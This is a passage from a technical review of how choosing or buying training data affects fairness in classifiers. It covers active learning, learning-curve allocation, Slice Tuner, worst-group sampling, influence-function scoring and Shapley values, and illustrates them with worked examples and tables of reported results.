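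The argument therefore holds only if the new data makes the groups more alike, or reduces sampling error, by enough to outweigh the harm from the added shift. The method built on it also needs a clean validation set that records people's groups and comes from the same population as the test data. Even then, lowering an upper bound does not guarantee that the loss falls. The bounds also concern average loss, which is related to demographic parity only under further conditions. New examples with the same features cannot move the frontier beyond the limits set by noise and unequal base rates.

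### Does accuracy-driven labelling improve fairness by itself?

Branchaud-Charron and colleagues compared BALD with random labelling on artificial images, and *Fairness Without Harm* includes the same comparison on real data. *FairBED* (Hedman, Alger and colleagues, 2026) includes entropy sampling as a baseline. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) tests least-confidence sampling, which ranks cases in the same order as entropy when there are two classes. The table gives absolute gaps.

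| Source and method | Data | Measure | Random | Accuracy-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branchaud-Charron and colleagues, BALD | Letters, one colour rare | Accuracy difference | 0.047 | 0.021 |
| | Letters, colour tied to letter | Accuracy difference | 0.107 | 0.036 |
| *Fairness Without Harm*, BALD | Celebrity photographs, "young" | Demographic parity | 0.158 | 0.165 |
| | Adult, by age | Demographic parity | 0.209 | 0.203 |
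| | COMPAS, by race | Demographic parity | 0.305 | 0.313 |
| Hedman and colleagues, entropy | Census income, by sex | Demographic parity | 0.244 | 0.181 |
| | Student graduation, by gender | Demographic parity | 0.166 | 0.108 |
| Silcock and Löwe, least confidence | Hate speech, by religion targeted | Equal opportunity | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| | News articles, by topic | Equal opportunity | 0.22 | 0.22 |

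The clearest success comes from the most favourable data. Branchaud-Charron and colleagues generated images of the letters a and d in red or blue, without labelling errors or inherent noise, so labels could resolve almost all the uncertainty. BALD also raised accuracy from 88.5 to 94.1 percent when one colour was rare. When colour was tied to letter, acquiring equal numbers of each colour left a gap of 0.103, so colour balance alone does not explain BALD's success.

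On the real data in *Fairness Without Harm*, BALD and random labelling differ by at most 0.008 in these rows, well within the variation between the three runs. *Fairness Without Harm* first resampled Adult and COMPAS to balance groups and labels, which left BALD less imbalance to correct. In the deliberately skewed TravelTime data from the previous section, labelling the least certain cases widened the gap.

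Whether a selection method improves fairness can also depend on the measure. In Hedman and colleagues' census data, entropy sampling narrowed the demographic parity gap and raised accuracy from 82.9 to 84.1 percent. But when they trained a model that also received each person's sex, entropy sampling made it rely more on sex than random labelling did. Changing the recorded sex moved the model's predictions by 0.086 on average with entropy sampling, compared with 0.059 with random labelling.

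Silcock and Löwe's results depend on what the classifier had learned at the start. On hate speech, all 50 initial positive examples targeted Muslims. After 1,000 more labels, least-confidence sampling found 2 percent of the hate speech against other religions, compared with 17 percent for random labelling. The classifier was wrong about these comments with high confidence, so their entropy was low and the method seldom selected them for labelling. Its equal opportunity gap is nevertheless smaller in the table, because it found only 10 percent of the anti-Muslim hate speech, compared with 49 percent for random labelling. On news articles, the same method found 90 percent of the topic missing from the initial examples, compared with 56 percent for random labelling. The two gaps of 0.22 are in opposite directions, because least-confidence sampling favoured the topic that had been missing. Silcock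 and Löwe suggest that the news topics were easy enough for a few labelled articles to correct the classifier.

Where a method measures uncertainty in an image also affects fairness. In *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation*, Danaee, Gaillochet and colleagues (2026) trained a model to outline a small structure in synthetic brain scans, after deforming that structure in one group to make the task harder. Averaging entropy over the whole scan selected more scans from the easier group and gave the least fair results. Averaging it only around the structure favoured the harder group and narrowed the gap between the groups, even though the score didn't use group membership.

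All of these tests treat the recorded labels as correct. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, used uncertainty sampling to train a detector of offensive tweets on labels from annotators biased against African American English. As the training set grew, the difference in accuracy between dialects shrank towards zero when measured against those labels, but widened when measured against more careful reference labels.

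## Deciding how many points to take from each group

A buyer who knows only each candidate point's group can decide how many points to take from each group, then pick at random within the groups. The best split depends on how fast each group's loss falls as the classifier is trained on more points from that group, a relationship called a learning curve.

Suppose a lender has 900 training examples from group A and 100 from group B, the same proportions as among its customers, and can afford 300 more. Both groups have the learning curve 6/√n, where n is the number of training examples from that group, so the loss is 0.20 for A and 0.60 for B.

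| Bought from A and B | Loss for A | Loss for B | Gap | Average loss per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.2400 |
| 270 and 30 | 0.175 | 0.526 | 0.351 | 0.2105 |
| 156 and 144 | 0.185 | 0.384 | 0.199 | 0.2046 |
| 0 and 300 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.2100 |

One more example lowers 6/√n by about 3/n^1.5. The average loss is lowest when the last example from each group reduces it by the same amount:

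0.9 × 3/n_A^1.5 = 0.1 × 3/n_B^1.5

This gives n_A = 9^(2/3) × n_B, or about 4.33 n_B. Out of 1,300 examples, about 1,056 should come from A and 244 from B, so the lender buys 156 more from A and 144 more from B, which leaves a gap near 0.20. Spending the whole budget on B halves that gap and raises the average loss only from about 0.205 to 0.210. Buying in proportion to the population, 270 from A and 30 from B, leaves a larger gap and a higher average loss than spending everything on B.

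*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* derives the same kind of condition more generally. A group should get more of a fixed sampling budget if it has more weight in the objective or if estimates for it are noisier. This resembles Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule for surveys, which sets each group's sample size in proportion to the group's population times the standard deviation of its answers.

### Fitting learning curves to real groups

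In practice, a group's loss also depends on the other groups' data, and some of it may remain however much data the buyer adds. Rolf and colleagues model this as

loss of group g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group, n is the total number and δ_g is the loss that remains with unlimited data. The constants σ_g and τ_g measure how much the group gains from its own data and from data in general. If p and q are the same for every group, the average loss is lowest when group g's share of the training data is

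α_g = (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all groups

where γ_g is the group's share of the population. In the lender's case p is 1/2 and σ is the same for both groups, so B's share should be 0.1^(2/3) / (0.1^(2/3) + 0.9^(2/3)) = 0.188, or 244 of 1,300. Rolf and colleagues prove that when σ is equal across groups, a group that makes up less than an equal share of the population should get at least its population share of the data, and usually more. Even a buyer who cares only about average loss should therefore over-represent small groups in this case.

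The fitted curves differ greatly between datasets. For photographs of animals and vehicles, nearly all of a group's improvement came from its own data. The fitted error on animals falls from about 14 percent with 1,000 animal photographs to 5 percent with 10,000. For women in the Adult census data, the same tenfold increase in women's records, within a training set of fixed size, would lower the error by only about 0.02 percentage points. The estimate of σ for women is imprecise, but it gives little reason to expect that replacing men's records with women's would improve accuracy on women.

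The model also assumes that more data never raises a group's loss. Rolf and colleagues found an exception in their skin images, which came from several studies. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. Leaving this study out raised the probability that the classifier ranked a malignant image from the other studies above a benign one from 0.890 to 0.905.

Rolf and colleagues tested whether a small sample can guide a larger purchase. They took 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books, fitted both curves, and chose the split with the lowest predicted loss for the worse-off genre. Over ten trials, this split gave a lower loss for the worse-off genre on average than equal or proportional sampling, without raising the overall loss. However, the recommended split depended heavily on which reviews the initial sample contained. For a purchase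 of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82 percent.

Alloula and colleagues had the same trouble when they tried power-law curves on medical images and online comments. Small changes in the data substantially altered the fits, so they used straight lines instead. They advise against setting precise targets, such as 35 percent women and 65 percent men, and suggest asking only whether the mix matters and roughly how much.

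### Slice Tuner: buying and refitting in rounds

*Slice Tuner*, by Tae and Whang, deals with unreliable curves by refitting them as data arrives. The user divides the data into slices, such as combinations of race and sex. For each slice, the system trains classifiers on random subsets of different sizes, measures their loss on held-out examples, and fits a curve of the form b × n^(−a). It averages five such curves, each giving more weight to larger subsets because losses measured after training on a few examples are erratic. To save time, it shrinks all the slices by the same percentage at once, so each training run adds a point to every curve. In tests on photographs of clothing, this made the system about 11 times faster.

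The system then solves for d_i, the number of examples to buy for slice i:

minimise Σ b_i (s_i + d_i)^(−a_i) + λ Σ max{0, b_i (s_i + d_i)^(−a_i) / L − 1}

subject to Σ C_i d_i = B

Here s_i is the slice's current size, C_i is the cost of one example, B is the budget and L is the current average loss. The first sum is the predicted loss, and the second penalizes slices whose predicted loss is above L. A larger λ gives fairness more weight. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and standard software can solve it quickly.

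The first sum counts every slice equally, regardless of its share of the population. In the lender's case, the system would therefore spend the whole budget on B even with λ = 0, because an extra example reduces B's loss more than A's until B has as many examples as A. To minimise the average loss per customer, a user would have to add population weights.

Solving the problem only once assumes that buying data for one slice does not affect the others. Tae and Whang tested this on photographs of faces by adding only white men. The loss fell for white women but rose for most other groups. They found that such effects grow as the ratio between the largest and smallest slice changes, so Slice Tuner limits how much this ratio can change in each round. Suppose two slices have 10 examples each and the solution is to buy 10 for one and 40 for the other, which would raise the ratio from 1 to 2.5.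 If the ratio may change by at most 1, the system buys half of each amount, 5 and 20, which brings the ratio to 2. It then refits the curves and solves the problem again with the remaining budget.

Refitting clearly reduced unfairness on the clothing photographs. Tae and Whang measure unfairness as the average absolute difference between a slice's loss and the overall loss. Buying 6,000 images all at once reduced it from 0.255 to 0.174, while buying them in four rounds reduced it to 0.134.

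The next table compares Slice Tuner with acquiring the same number of examples for every slice. The slices started at equal sizes, and the budget was 3,000 examples for the photographs and 300 for Adult.

| Data | Loss: before / equal / Slice Tuner | Unfairness: before / equal / Slice Tuner |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing photographs | 0.472 / 0.355 / 0.341 | 0.283 / 0.230 / 0.173 |
| Face photographs | 0.562 / 0.554 / 0.547 | 0.091 / 0.081 / 0.071 |
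| Adult | 0.263 / 0.257 / 0.253 | 0.103 / 0.099 / 0.094 |

The advantage is large for clothing, where some items are much harder to recognise than others, and small for Adult. Raising λ from 0 to 10 also had almost no effect on Adult. Slice Tuner helped even when the curves were noisy. With only 30 clothing images per slice at the start and a budget of 500, it achieved an unfairness of 0.259, compared with 0.302 for equal purchases, because the solver requires only a rough estimate of which curves are high and steep. Tae and Whang report losses on the same validation set that guided the purchases. This may make the results look slightly better than they are, though choosing a few purchase quantities leaves less room for overfitting than choosing individual examples.

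Slice Tuner can also account for some slices being harder to collect. Tae and Whang paid online workers 4 cents for every face photograph, but in the calculation they set each slice's cost in proportion to the average time a search took. A photograph of an Indian woman therefore counted as 1.5 times as costly as one of a Black man. The system assumes that the buyer can order data from a chosen slice. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (2026) instead studies sources that each supply a fixed, known mix of groups at their own price.

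### Drawing from the worst-off group

A simpler approach fits no curves and keeps drawing from whichever group currently has the highest loss. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, use it to look for the model whose worst-off group has the lowest possible loss. They prefer this goal to equal performance because a classifier can make groups equal simply by getting worse at the better-off one. The algorithm has four steps:

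1. Measure each group's loss on held-out data.
2. Draw a new labelled example from the group with the highest loss.
3. Adjust the model slightly to reduce its loss on that example.
4. Repeat for T rounds, then return the average of the model's parameters over all rounds.

For models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression, Abernethy and colleagues prove that

expected loss of the worst-off group ≤ lowest achievable value + WL/√T + 2R

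where W is how far the parameters can move from their starting point, L is how steeply the loss can change, and R bounds the error in the held-out estimates. Four times as many rounds halve the middle term, but they do not reduce R, which depends on the group with the fewest held-out examples. A faster variant, whose optimisation error shrinks as 1/T, reweights existing data and draws nothing new.

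In a test on about 100,000 hospital records, the method predicted readmission for the two oldest age groups better than ordinary training did. On two smaller datasets, the worst-off group's loss fell while the losses of other groups typically rose. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only the highest loss. The researchers drew repeatedly from data they already had, so these experiments provide little evidence about how the method performs when each new example costs money.

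Always following the measured losses can also go wrong. If the first few examples from a group happen to be easy, its measured loss will be too low and the algorithm may neglect it. Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, address this by treating the groups as options in a bandit problem, in which a method must repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs. In the practical version, each group's score is

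measured loss + c/√N

where N is the number of training examples drawn from the group. With c = 0.1, a group with a loss of 0.29 and 25 examples scores 0.310, while one with a loss of 0.30 and 400 examples scores 0.305. The algorithm therefore draws from the less familiar group, despite its lower measured loss. It also draws from any group whose count has fallen below a slowly rising minimum. Each draw takes two examples, one for training and one for measuring loss, so half the budget goes on measurement.

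Shekhar and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, the worst-off group's loss approaches the best achievable value at a rate of about √(log n / n), where n is the budget. They also show that on some problems no method can achieve a faster rate than 1/√n. The proof assumes that a classifier fitted to one group always does better on that group than on any other. Abernethy and colleagues object that this assumption often fails in practice, and Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when one group is much easier to classify.

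In an artificial problem where the easier group should supply about 23 percent of the data, the algorithm converged to the right mix, while pure worst-group sampling often settled on a wrong one. Occasional random draws worked about as well as the more elaborate score. On face photographs, accuracy was lowest for Asian people, who made up 14 percent of the data. Adaptive sampling achieved a higher worst-group accuracy than equal or proportional sampling. On the Adult dataset, every method eventually reached about 80.5 percent accuracy for the worst-off group. Adaptive sampling needed fewer examples than equal sampling to reach that level, but then kept collecting data for a group that could hardly improve.

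To avoid such waste, Shekhar and colleagues added a term that favours groups whose accuracy is still rising. In an artificial test where one group's accuracy could not improve, the term raised the other group's accuracy by four percentage points without reducing the lowest accuracy.

### Choosing a mix of groups and labels

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, extend the choice to the four combinations of a binary label and a binary attribute such as sex. They assume the features follow normal distributions and estimate how easily a classifier can separate the two labels and the two attribute values. They use these estimates to calculate the classifier's expected accuracy for any mix of training data, then differentiate the accuracy formula to find which small change in the mix would most increase average accuracy across the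 four combinations.

For moderately separable features, a perfectly balanced mix has a predicted accuracy of 0.921. About a tenth of the 117,649 mixes examined reach at least 0.918, and many of these are far from balanced. A buyer may therefore be able to stop well before buying enough rare examples to balance the data.

In experiments on three image datasets and one text dataset, following the calculated direction improved accuracy faster than moving towards balance. But Pan and colleagues chose starting mixes where their theory predicted a large difference, and their procedure removed examples as well as adding them. Someone who can only add data from an arbitrary starting point may gain less.

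### Equal losses and demographic parity

Choosing data to help the group with the highest error rate can widen the demographic parity gap. The résumé-screening program described earlier makes 22 mistakes among 100 women and 20 among 100 men, so a worst-group sampler would select more women's records. If training on them makes the program reject six more unsuitable women, the women's error rate falls to 0.16 and the highest error rate falls from 0.22 to the men's 0.20. But the gap widens from −0.26 to −0.32, as in the earlier table of corrections.

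On Adult, the sampler would not choose women, because Shekhar and colleagues found that the classifier was least accurate for white men, although they already made up 63 percent of the records. Only 11 percent of women have the favourable label, so a classifier that rejected every woman would be right about 89 percent of them. If the buyer took 100 women's records at random, about 89 would have unfavourable labels, and adding women's records with unfavourable labels tends to widen the gap.

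Slice Tuner allows slicing by both group and label, which is a partial remedy. If the classifier has the same error rate in all four group-label cells, it satisfies equalized odds. With an error rate of 20 percent in each cell, the résumé-screening program would favour 44 percent of women and 56 percent of men. The demographic parity gap would shrink from −0.26 to −0.12, and the remaining gap would come from the difference in base rates. But the buyer can order from a particular cell only if the labels are visible before purchase.

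## Scoring each candidate by its estimated effect on fairness

Deciding how many examples to take from each group leaves the choice within each group to chance. A buyer who can see the candidates' features and labels can choose among them by estimating how much each one would change the fairness gap. Retraining the classifier with a candidate added would give the exact change, but this takes one training run per candidate. An influence function approximates the change using a single trained model. *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization* (2026) traces influence functions to robust statistics, where they measure how a tiny change to one observation affects an estimate.

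### From one example to the fairness gap

Training on n examples finds the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(z_i, θ)

where z_i is the i-th example. Suppose a candidate z joins the training data with a small weight ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ). At the new minimum the gradient, which is the list of slopes with respect to each parameter, is zero:

∇L(θ) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0

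Differentiating this condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H × dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z, θ*) = 0,  so  dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, and describes how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum. Adding one whole example is the same as setting ε to 1/n, so the parameters change by approximately

Δθ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

The candidate's gradient determines which way it pulls the parameters. The Hessian determines how strongly the existing examples hold them in place.

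The next step is to convert a change in parameters into a change in the gap. A gap computed from yes-or-no predictions is unsuitable, because a tiny change in the parameters usually changes no prediction. The usual solution is a smoothed gap F, such as the protected group's average predicted probability minus the other group's. By the chain rule,

ΔF ≈ −(1/n) ∇F(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable, so that H exists, and strictly convex, so that the loss has a single minimum and H has an inverse. Logistic regression normally meets these conditions, but neural networks do not. For a model with p parameters, Ekta and Pradhan estimate that computing and inverting H takes about np² + p³ operations, after which scoring each candidate takes only about p. This is little computation for a model with 100 parameters, but for a network with a million, H would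 have a trillion entries.

### A worked example

Suppose a logistic regression model is trained on 100 examples, 80 from group A and 20 from group B, and its only parameters are one intercept for each group. It predicts each group's base rate. With 40 positives in A and 6 in B, the rates are 0.50 and 0.30, so the gap (B minus A) is −0.20.

In logistic regression, the slope of the loss with respect to the intercept is p − y, where p is now the predicted probability and y is the label. For a positive B example it is 0.30 − 1 = −0.70. The Hessian entry for B's intercept is B's share of the data times p(1 − p), or 0.20 × 0.21 = 0.042. Adding the example therefore raises the intercept by about

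(1/100) × 0.70 / 0.042 = 0.167

The predicted probability rises by p(1 − p) = 0.21 for each unit of intercept, so the estimated rise in B's rate is 0.21 × 0.167 = 0.035, or 3.5 points. This is close to the result of retraining, which gives a rate of 7/21 = 0.333, a rise of 3.3 points.

By the same calculation, a negative A example narrows the gap by 0.6 points, a positive A example widens it by 0.6, and a negative B example widens it by 1.5. The helpful cells are the same ones that the earlier decomposition identified, but the scores also show that one positive B example narrows the gap more than five negative A examples combined.

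The estimates are much less reliable for a batch.

| Positive B examples added | Estimated rate for B | Actual rate for B | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.335 | 0.333 | −0.167 |
| 6 | 0.510 | 0.462 | −0.038 |
| 8 | 0.580 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 0.650 | 0.533 | +0.033 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.650 | +0.150 |

According to the scores, ten examples should add 35 points, but they add 23. A buyer who relied on the scores would stop at six examples, leaving a gap of nearly four points. Eight examples close the gap, and adding more opens it in the other direction. After 27, the gap is wider than it was at the start.

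The error arises because each purchase reduces the effect of the next. In this model, a positive B example raises B's positive rate, p, by about (1 − p)/n_B, where n_B is the number of B examples. The estimate falls from 3.5 points for the first example to 1.8 for the ninth because both p and n_B have risen.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes this as a general problem. Adding up individual scores assumes that examples act independently, but the highest-scoring examples tend to be similar, so selecting from the top of the ranking produces a redundant set. The paper adds a term for each pair of examples and discounts candidates whose effects overlap with those already chosen. In the worked example, a second-order correction lowers the estimate for ten examples from 35 points to 17.5, which is closer to the actual 23 but now too low. Buying in small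 batches and rescoring after each one is safer, but requires recomputing the Hessian. Some methods instead combine influence scores with a bandit algorithm that retrains on trial batches.

A smoothed gap can also improve without any change in decisions. If the lender in this example approved everyone with a probability of at least 0.5, the first seven purchases would not change the outcome for any member of B.

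### Inf-acq: ranking by influence on real data

Ekta and Pradhan's method, Inf-acq, scores every example once for a logistic regression model, then adds examples in order of score. They define an example's impact as the disparity before adding it minus the disparity afterwards, so a positive number means improvement. Disparity must mean the absolute size of the gap here, because using the signed gap, which starts at −18 points on Adult, would put the most harmful examples first.

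| Dataset and protected attribute | Data added | Effect on the demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit, age | 4% | From −8 points to about 0 |
| COMPAS, race | 15% | 64% smaller |
| COMPAS, race | 35% | Removed |
| Adult, sex | 5% | From −18 to −4 points |
| Adult, sex | 35% | To −2 points, the smallest gap reached |

Progress on Adult was fast at first and then nearly stopped. Women with a favourable label, whose examples should help most, make up less than 4 percent of Adult, so there may have been none left to add by then. On COMPAS, after adding more than 30 percent, the method moved from the protected group's favourable examples to the other group. The gap then reversed direction but remained smaller than at the start.

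The gap also reversed on German Credit, by less than one point, after 35 to 38 additions. Overshoot is a simpler explanation than Ekta and Pradhan's, which is that examples further down the list have negative estimated impact. Only a small part of a ranking with hundreds of entries had been added after 35 examples, and the worked example shows that a gap can reverse even when every added example started with a positive score. A buyer can avoid overshoot by measuring the gap after each batch and stopping when it reaches zero.

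A more basic limitation is that Inf-acq chose only from examples already in the training data in these experiments. It ranks them and adds another copy of each one it selects, which has the same effect as doubling that example's weight. Ekta and Pradhan leave selection from a separate pool to future work. The formula applies equally to new candidates with known labels, but the results in the table do not show how much new people's records would help.

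In Ekta and Pradhan's tests, Inf-acq was faster than retraining for every example, and its advantage grew with the size of the dataset. It took 3.7 seconds instead of 21.5 on German Credit, 18 instead of 568 on COMPAS, and 132 instead of 6,915 on Adult. These speedups are smaller than the "orders of magnitude" that Ekta and Pradhan describe. DeepDiver, the coverage method, took under five seconds on each dataset but usually failed to narrow the gap.

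### Scoring candidates whose group is unknown

The influence formula does not include a candidate's group unless the classifier uses it as a feature. Group membership is otherwise needed only to compute F, which a buyer can do on a separate validation set. *Fairness Without Harm* uses this property in Fair Influential Sampling (FIS), a method that requires group membership only for the validation set.

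FIS also avoids the Hessian. It considers a single step of gradient descent on the candidate z, which changes the parameters w to w − η ∇ℓ(w, z), where η is the step size. The effects on the validation set are then approximately

accuracy influence = −η Σ ⟨∇ℓ(w, z), ∇ℓ(w, v)⟩

fairness influence = −η Σ ⟨∇ℓ(w, z), ∇φ(w, v)⟩

Each sum runs over the validation examples v, and φ is a smoothed fairness penalty. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies matching entries of two lists and adds the results. Negative scores are good because they correspond to an estimated drop in the penalty. For example, if the candidate's gradient is (1, −2), the summed fairness gradient is (3, −1) and η is 0.01, the inner product is 5 and the penalty falls by about 0.05. The two gradients point in similar directions, so a step that reduces the candidate's loss also reduces the unfairness.

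This takes little enough compute to use with neural networks, but the score no longer reflects how much data each group already has. In the worked example, a gradient step on a positive B example narrows the gap by 0.147η and a step on a negative A example narrows it by 0.125η, so the two look almost equally useful. With full retraining, the first is more than five times as useful as the second. The shortcut is more reasonable within FIS, which continues training the existing model on the new examples instead of starting again.

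Both scores need the candidate's label, which the buyer has not yet paid for. *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition* notes that selection must then rely on expected influence, an average over the possible labels weighted by their predicted probabilities. These probabilities cannot simply come from the current classifier, because the average would then be zero for every candidate when training uses the standard log loss. Under that loss, labels that follow the classifier's own predictions produce no change on average. For a B candidate in the worked example, the average would be 0.30 × 3.5 − 0.70 × 1.5 = 0.

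FIS instead guesses one label, called a proxy label, and checks it later:

1. Train a classifier on the existing labelled data and record its validation accuracy.
2. Give each candidate the label that would have the smallest effect on accuracy, positive or negative.
3. Keep the candidates whose accuracy and fairness influences are both zero or negative.
4. Request the true labels of those with the most negative fairness influence, and recompute their scores.
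5. Reject any that no longer meet the conditions, and request more labels until r examples have passed.
6. Continue training on the r examples, then start the next round. At the end, discard any version of the classifier whose validation accuracy has fallen too far.

For logistic regression, the proxy label is the one to which the classifier gives the higher probability, because the size of the gradient is proportional to |p − y|. This can exclude the most useful candidates. In the worked example, every B candidate has a probability of 0.30 and receives a negative proxy label, so adding any of them appears to widen the gap. FIS would request none of their labels, even if three in ten were the positives needed to narrow the gap. A classifier with more features would give some B candidates higher probabilities, but FIS would still tend to skip suitable members of the protected group whose probabilities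 the classifier greatly underestimates.

The rejection step also affects the budget. *Fairness Without Harm* calls r the label budget per round, but the loop stops only when r examples have passed the test, so requested labels that fail appear not to count. If half of them failed, a round with r = 256 would use 512 labels. Falcon counts the labels it sets aside towards its budget. Random labelling keeps every label it requests, so a comparison at equal r may let FIS request more labels than random labelling does. If annotators are paid by the label, methods should be compared at the same number of requests.

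The theoretical case for FIS rests on the earlier upper bound on risk disparity, the amount by which one group's average loss exceeds the population's. The fairness score is meant to make the groups' data more alike, while the accuracy condition limits the harm from moving the training data away from the test population. *Fairness Without Harm* proves that, under certain conditions, risk disparity is a lower bound on the demographic parity gap, but reducing this lower bound does not necessarily reduce the gap. The résumé-screening program, for example, has nearly equal error rates but a large demographic parity gap.

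The experiments compare FIS with random labelling and with ISAL, which selects examples only by their influence on accuracy. Each entry gives accuracy, then the absolute demographic parity gap.

| Data | Random | ISAL | FIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA photographs, "young", by gender | 0.763 / 0.158 | 0.781 / 0.180 | 0.763 / 0.104 |
| Adult, by age | 0.765 / 0.209 | 0.765 / 0.215 | 0.766 / 0.214 |
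| COMPAS, by race | 0.689 / 0.305 | 0.697 / 0.308 | 0.690 / 0.299 |

ISAL never had a smaller gap than random labelling, so selecting by influence helps fairness only if the score measures the effect on fairness. FIS did best on the celebrity photographs, but its gap had a standard deviation of 0.059 across three runs, larger than its advantage of 0.054. When the task was to predict "attractive", FIS reduced the gap from 0.367 to 0.285, while accuracy fell from 0.696 to 0.680. On Adult, FIS did not narrow the demographic parity gap, although the equal opportunity gap was slightly smaller, at 0.113 instead of 0.127. The difference on COMPAS was well within the variation between runs.

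A buyer with a validation set that records groups could also train on it directly. *Fairness Without Harm* tests this by taking the classifier trained on random labels and training it further on the validation set with a fairness penalty. On Adult, this gave a gap of 0.161 with an accuracy of 0.762, a better result for demographic parity than FIS's in the table. On COMPAS, the gap fell to 0.136, but accuracy dropped to 0.604. On CelebA, accuracy in predicting "smiling" fell from 0.853 to 0.801 for a small reduction in the gap. Scoring candidates may therefore be worthwhile where training on the validation set lowers accuracy too much.

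The validation sets contained 1,996 people for CelebA, 1,800 for Adult and 247 for COMPAS. Cutting the COMPAS set to a twentieth of its size, about 12 people, barely changed accuracy and slightly reduced the fairness gap, from 0.313 to 0.289. *Fairness Without Harm* presents this as evidence of robustness, but it may also mean that the validation set contributed little to the selection on COMPAS.

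### Why group membership is often missing

Organisations often lack group data because of privacy law, or because they fear legal trouble from collecting it. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) point to the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts the collection and use of attributes such as ethnicity. They add that outside auditors also struggle to get this data, even where a law requires an audit, as New York City's Local Law 144 does for automated hiring tools. The EU's AI Act will require testing of high-risk systems, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

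US lenders face a different problem. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how lenders test for discrimination. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits disparate treatment, which means basing credit decisions on characteristics such as race. Courts have consistently read it to prohibit disparate impact too, meaning unjustified differences in outcomes. Lenders are reluctant to collect demographic data, perhaps partly because the law requires them to test for discrimination once they have it. Many instead estimate race from surnames and addresses. By June 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had removed disparate impact liability from Regulation B, which implements the Act, but this does not settle what the Act itself prohibits.

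Even when a lender has group data, the people building its models are often not allowed to see it. Several interviewees described a strict separation between modellers and the team that tests for discrimination. One modeller could be told to change a model without seeing the test results. Another institution gave modellers an automatic bias estimator but limited the number of runs, because someone who ran it 150 times could indirectly recover demographic information.

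FIS fits these practices only in part. It needs no group data for the pool, but it uses the validation set's group data to score large numbers of candidates in each round, which is far more feedback than a few runs of a bias estimator would give. Many lenders also believe they aren't allowed to use protected characteristics at any point in developing a model, so they might object to FIS even though its classifier never receives anyone's group as an input.

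Ramineni and colleagues estimate the gap without recording any applicant's group. Suppose a bank knows its applicants' savings and occupations, and a census gives ethnicity by occupation. Many combinations of savings, occupation and ethnicity are consistent with both sources, and their method calculates the gap for each one. In 25,000 simulated cases, the true gap always lay within the resulting range. The average of the range was almost unbiased, but its error had a standard deviation of 0.151. An error that large could easily hide a gap of 0.10 or give it the wrong sign, and a selection method would then choose the wrong examples. The simulations also used only three yes-or-no variables, and the computation grows exponentially as variables are added.

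### Shapley values

Influence measures an example's effect on one particular training set. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a reward among cooperating players, averages an example's effect over all the sets it could join. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, apply it to training data. For example i in a dataset D,

φ_i = (1/|D|) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(|D| − 1, |S|)

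The sum runs over every subset S of D that leaves out i. Here v(S) is the performance of a classifier trained on S, and C(|D| − 1, |S|) is the number of such subsets of size |S|. Equivalently, the value of i is the average change in performance when i is added to the training set, taken over all orders in which the examples can be added.

Shapley values can detect effects that individual scores miss. In the earlier pool of 20 candidates, adding one or two positive B-high examples changed nothing, but adding three closed a gap of 0.50. Scored one at a time, all three examples get zero. Their Shapley values instead average how much the gap shrinks when each example is added, over every order of adding the three. The gap closes only when the last example is added, and each example is last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.167.

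The exact calculation is impractical for most datasets, since even 20 examples have 1,048,576 subsets. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders of the examples. Within each order, they stop once performance is close to that of the full dataset and count the remaining examples' contributions as zero. This works for accuracy because each new example usually matters less as the training set grows. It is riskier for fairness because the fairness gap may reach its full-dataset value early and then keep changing.

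Ghorbani and Zou used the values to choose new data. They started with 1,000 patients from the UK Biobank health database and calculated how much each contributed to predicting breast or skin cancer. They then trained a second model to predict these values from a patient's features and diagnosis, and used it to rank 2,000 new candidates. Predictions improved faster when they added the highest-ranked patients first than when they added patients at random, and adding the lowest-ranked patients could make predictions worse. They were trying to improve accuracy rather than fairness, and they had to know the candidates' diagnoses to rank them.

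*Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver, 2023) adapts Shapley values to equal opportunity and equalized odds. Its method, FairShap, needs no trained classifier. It computes these values with an exact shortcut for nearest-neighbour classification, in which the closest training examples determine each prediction.

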